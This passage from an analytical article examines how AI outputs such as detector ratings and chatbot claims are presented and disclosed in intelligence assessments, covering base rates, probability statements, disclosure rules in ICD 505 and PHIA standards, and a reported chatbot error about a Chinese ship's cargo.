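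But only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27 percent, were right. On the Yardstick, a flagged tile is "unlikely" to contain a launcher. A minister who reads that the detector found a launcher with high statistical confidence will believe nearly the opposite of what the test showed.

The average also hides differences between places. Suppose one tile in 20 comes from snowy mountain sites, where launchers are as rare as elsewhere but the detector catches only half of them and wrongly flags 20 percent of the empty tiles. At those sites, only 5 percent of its flags are correct.

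| What the analyst knows | What accuracy and consistency preserve | What the single rating preserves |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses 10% of launchers and flags 5% of empty tiles | 94.9% of outputs are right | "High" |
| Few tiles hold launchers, so only 27% of flags are right | Nothing | Nothing |
| At the mountain sites, only 5% of flags are right | Overall accuracy falls to 94.1% | Nothing |
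| The opponent has used decoys in this area | Nothing, if the test had no decoys | Nothing |

A much more useful detector could also get a high rating. If it missed half the launchers but flagged only 0.1 percent of the empty tiles, it would be 98.9 percent accurate, and 91 percent of its flags would be right. Both detectors would get the same rating, although a flag from the first is only weak evidence of a launcher.

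Hughes and colleagues could fairly reply that the rating is only one thing the analyst considers and she remains responsible for the judgement. If she still has the original measures, she can work out the 27 percent and write "unlikely". The danger is greater when one organisation produces the detection and another writes the assessment. According to the study, the number of measures is likely to shrink at each stage of the intelligence cycle, so the analyst who chooses the Yardstick term may never see the figures she needs.

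It would be safer, and far more informative than a single rating, to convert the measures into the probability that this particular claim is true and to state confidence separately. For a flag away from the mountains, the analyst could write that the object is unlikely to be a launcher, with a probability of about 27 percent. She could then add that her confidence is low because the figure comes from only 67 flags. With so few, chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 18 to 39 percent, which runs from "highly unlikely" almost to "realistic possibility".

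Even a good probability can hide disagreement. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article whose writer recalls that President Obama's advisers disagreed in 2011 about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. The writer imagines an AI system merging their estimates into a figure of 63.7 percent, which would have given the president a more precise number without showing him which evidence his advisers disagreed about. The writer also expects American agencies to use the same underlying models, so several assessments could agree because they share an error.

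### Telling the reader that AI was used

An assessment can give a sound probability without mentioning that a model contributed to it. There are several ways to disclose the model's role, and the reader learns quite different things from each.

A label is the quickest way to alert readers that a report used AI. The NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label is unusual in showing which step the machine performed. A plain statement that AI contributed could mean that a model corrected the spelling or that it supplied the main conclusion. Such a statement will also become less useful as AI spreads, because a label that appears on nearly every report can't help readers decide which ones to question.

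*Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes a stricter version, in which the writer adds a prominent notice, certifies that all the generated information is accurate, and cites each generated passage. Certification gives the writer a clear duty to check. But checking 40 generated claims at ten minutes each would take almost seven hours, and some writers will be tempted to sign without checking.

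A source description gives the reader more information. In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information that also covers classifiers and generative AI, Federal News Network reported. Pangea Research, a website on open-source intelligence, explains that analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. These details include an image classifier's training data, accuracy and confidence threshold, or a language model's version and the wording of the prompt.

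Analysts already describe a human source's access and reliability, and they can describe a model in much the same way. The comparison is useful mainly because it exposes missing information. An analyst who had to state how often a general chatbot correctly identifies ships' cargoes would probably have had to write "unknown", and a commander might have noticed. A description can still mislead if its accuracy figure comes from a different task.

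Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, in which readers with no technical knowledge can understand the assessment and an annex on the model's performance is available on request. This spares most readers the detail, but those who know least about AI are also least likely to know what to ask for, much as some officials in the exercise dropped out of the technical discussion.

Hughes and colleagues also recommend short, optional briefings by experts immediately before high-stakes meetings, and guidance on which meetings warrant one. An expert can answer a particular minister's question, and one official in the exercise said they could not have made a policy decision without such a discussion. But a briefing takes time that commanders may not have, and because it is optional, the people who need it most may skip it.

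### How disclosure can mislead

Telling decision-makers about the use of AI can make their decisions worse. One official interviewed for the CETaS study worried that a detailed account of a tool would lead decision-makers to give the tool too much weight and set other sources aside. A minister who has just read about an AI failure may instead dismiss a sound output from an unrelated system.

Suppose an analyst has already allowed for a detector's errors and concludes that an attack is 70 percent likely. The minister sees that AI contributed to the estimate, becomes suspicious and halves the odds, from 7:3 to 7:6. This counts the detector's errors twice and lowers his estimate to 54 percent. If the threshold for acting is 60 percent, he will hold back when the analyst's estimate would have led him to act.

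Participants in the study generally thought that most final reports need only state that AI was used, since the analyst is responsible for taking its limits into account. That works if the analyst has done so, but the cargo report on the Chinese ship shows that she may not have. If reports don't identify the model, readers also can't tell when two of them rely on the same one.

The argument seems to count more against vague disclosure than against disclosure itself. If readers learn that a detector contributed and that the stated probability already allows for its errors, they have less reason to discount that probability again. A practical test is to remove the AI output and see whether the judgement changes. The minister probably doesn't need to hear about the model if an attack would still be "likely" without it, but he should know how much depends on it if the judgement would fall to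 "unlikely". Under Directive 203, analysts are already expected to state any assumption that is the linchpin of an argument, and an AI output can play the same role.

### American and British rules

Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out the main American rules on AI in intelligence. The director signed it on 17 January 2025, and technical amendments followed under the next administration. Staff remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must register their models, audit them and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance.

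Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. The rule exempts cases where operations, security or the protection of sources prevents disclosure, and it does not define "substantially influenced". A model that chose 20 of 10,000 reports for an analyst to read may have influenced her conclusion more than one that drafted a paragraph she rewrote, but the second use is much easier to recognise.

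Most of the directive doesn't apply to free, publicly available AI that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An agency that builds its own chatbot must label the results. An analyst who lawfully puts a public question to a free chatbot doesn't have to under this directive, though under Directive 203 she should still identify the sources and methods behind her judgement. The chatbot in the ship case had used secret material, so the exemption probably wouldn't have covered it. But the directive may not have applied in that case anyway, because it binds the intelligence agencies and the analyst worked in a special operations command.

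Britain's general standards for assessments apply whether or not AI contributed. Under PHIA's Common Analytical Standards, analysts should use the Yardstick and a robust method of rating confidence, and should separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. Hughes and colleagues found that the intelligence agencies had detailed policies on using AI, but that the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems and no process for accrediting them. They recommended creating both, along with PHIA guidance on how to describe a model's uncertainty and when to mention AI. The government's public explanation, published eleven months later in March 2025, doesn't mention AI.

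### The Pentagon strategy and the missing joint standard

The US military has meanwhile been trying to spread AI quickly. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the department to become "AI-first" and to experiment with models from leading American companies, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* quotes his promise to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". His strategy includes programmes for intelligence work and operational planning, and wider access to generative AI. The department later said more than 1.3 million people had used its GenAI.mil platform and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months.

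At that scale, even rare mistakes add up. If one prompt in 100,000 put a serious false claim into a report, every 10 million prompts would produce 100 such reports. Most would probably concern routine matters, and colleagues might catch many of the rest, but only if someone has the job of checking.

CNN's anonymous sources said that the U.S. military has no standardised, joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. TechRadar, also citing CNN, adds that military organisations use different AI systems and that officials described varying ways of checking the results. Individual units may have their own rules, but a commander who receives reports from several units can't assume that "verified" means the same thing in each.

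Adding rules also has drawbacks. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that the US standards for analysis were designed for scarce, secret information and long written reports, and warns that following them can become a bureaucratic performance. In 2023 the NGA was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, so no standard could require a person to check each one.

A joint standard could avoid most of that burden by applying only to claims that would justify an attack, a boarding or an arrest. It could require reports to mark each such claim that came from a model. It could also require someone other than the writer to check the claim against the original record before forces move, which for the Chinese ship would have meant one person reading a cargo manifest.
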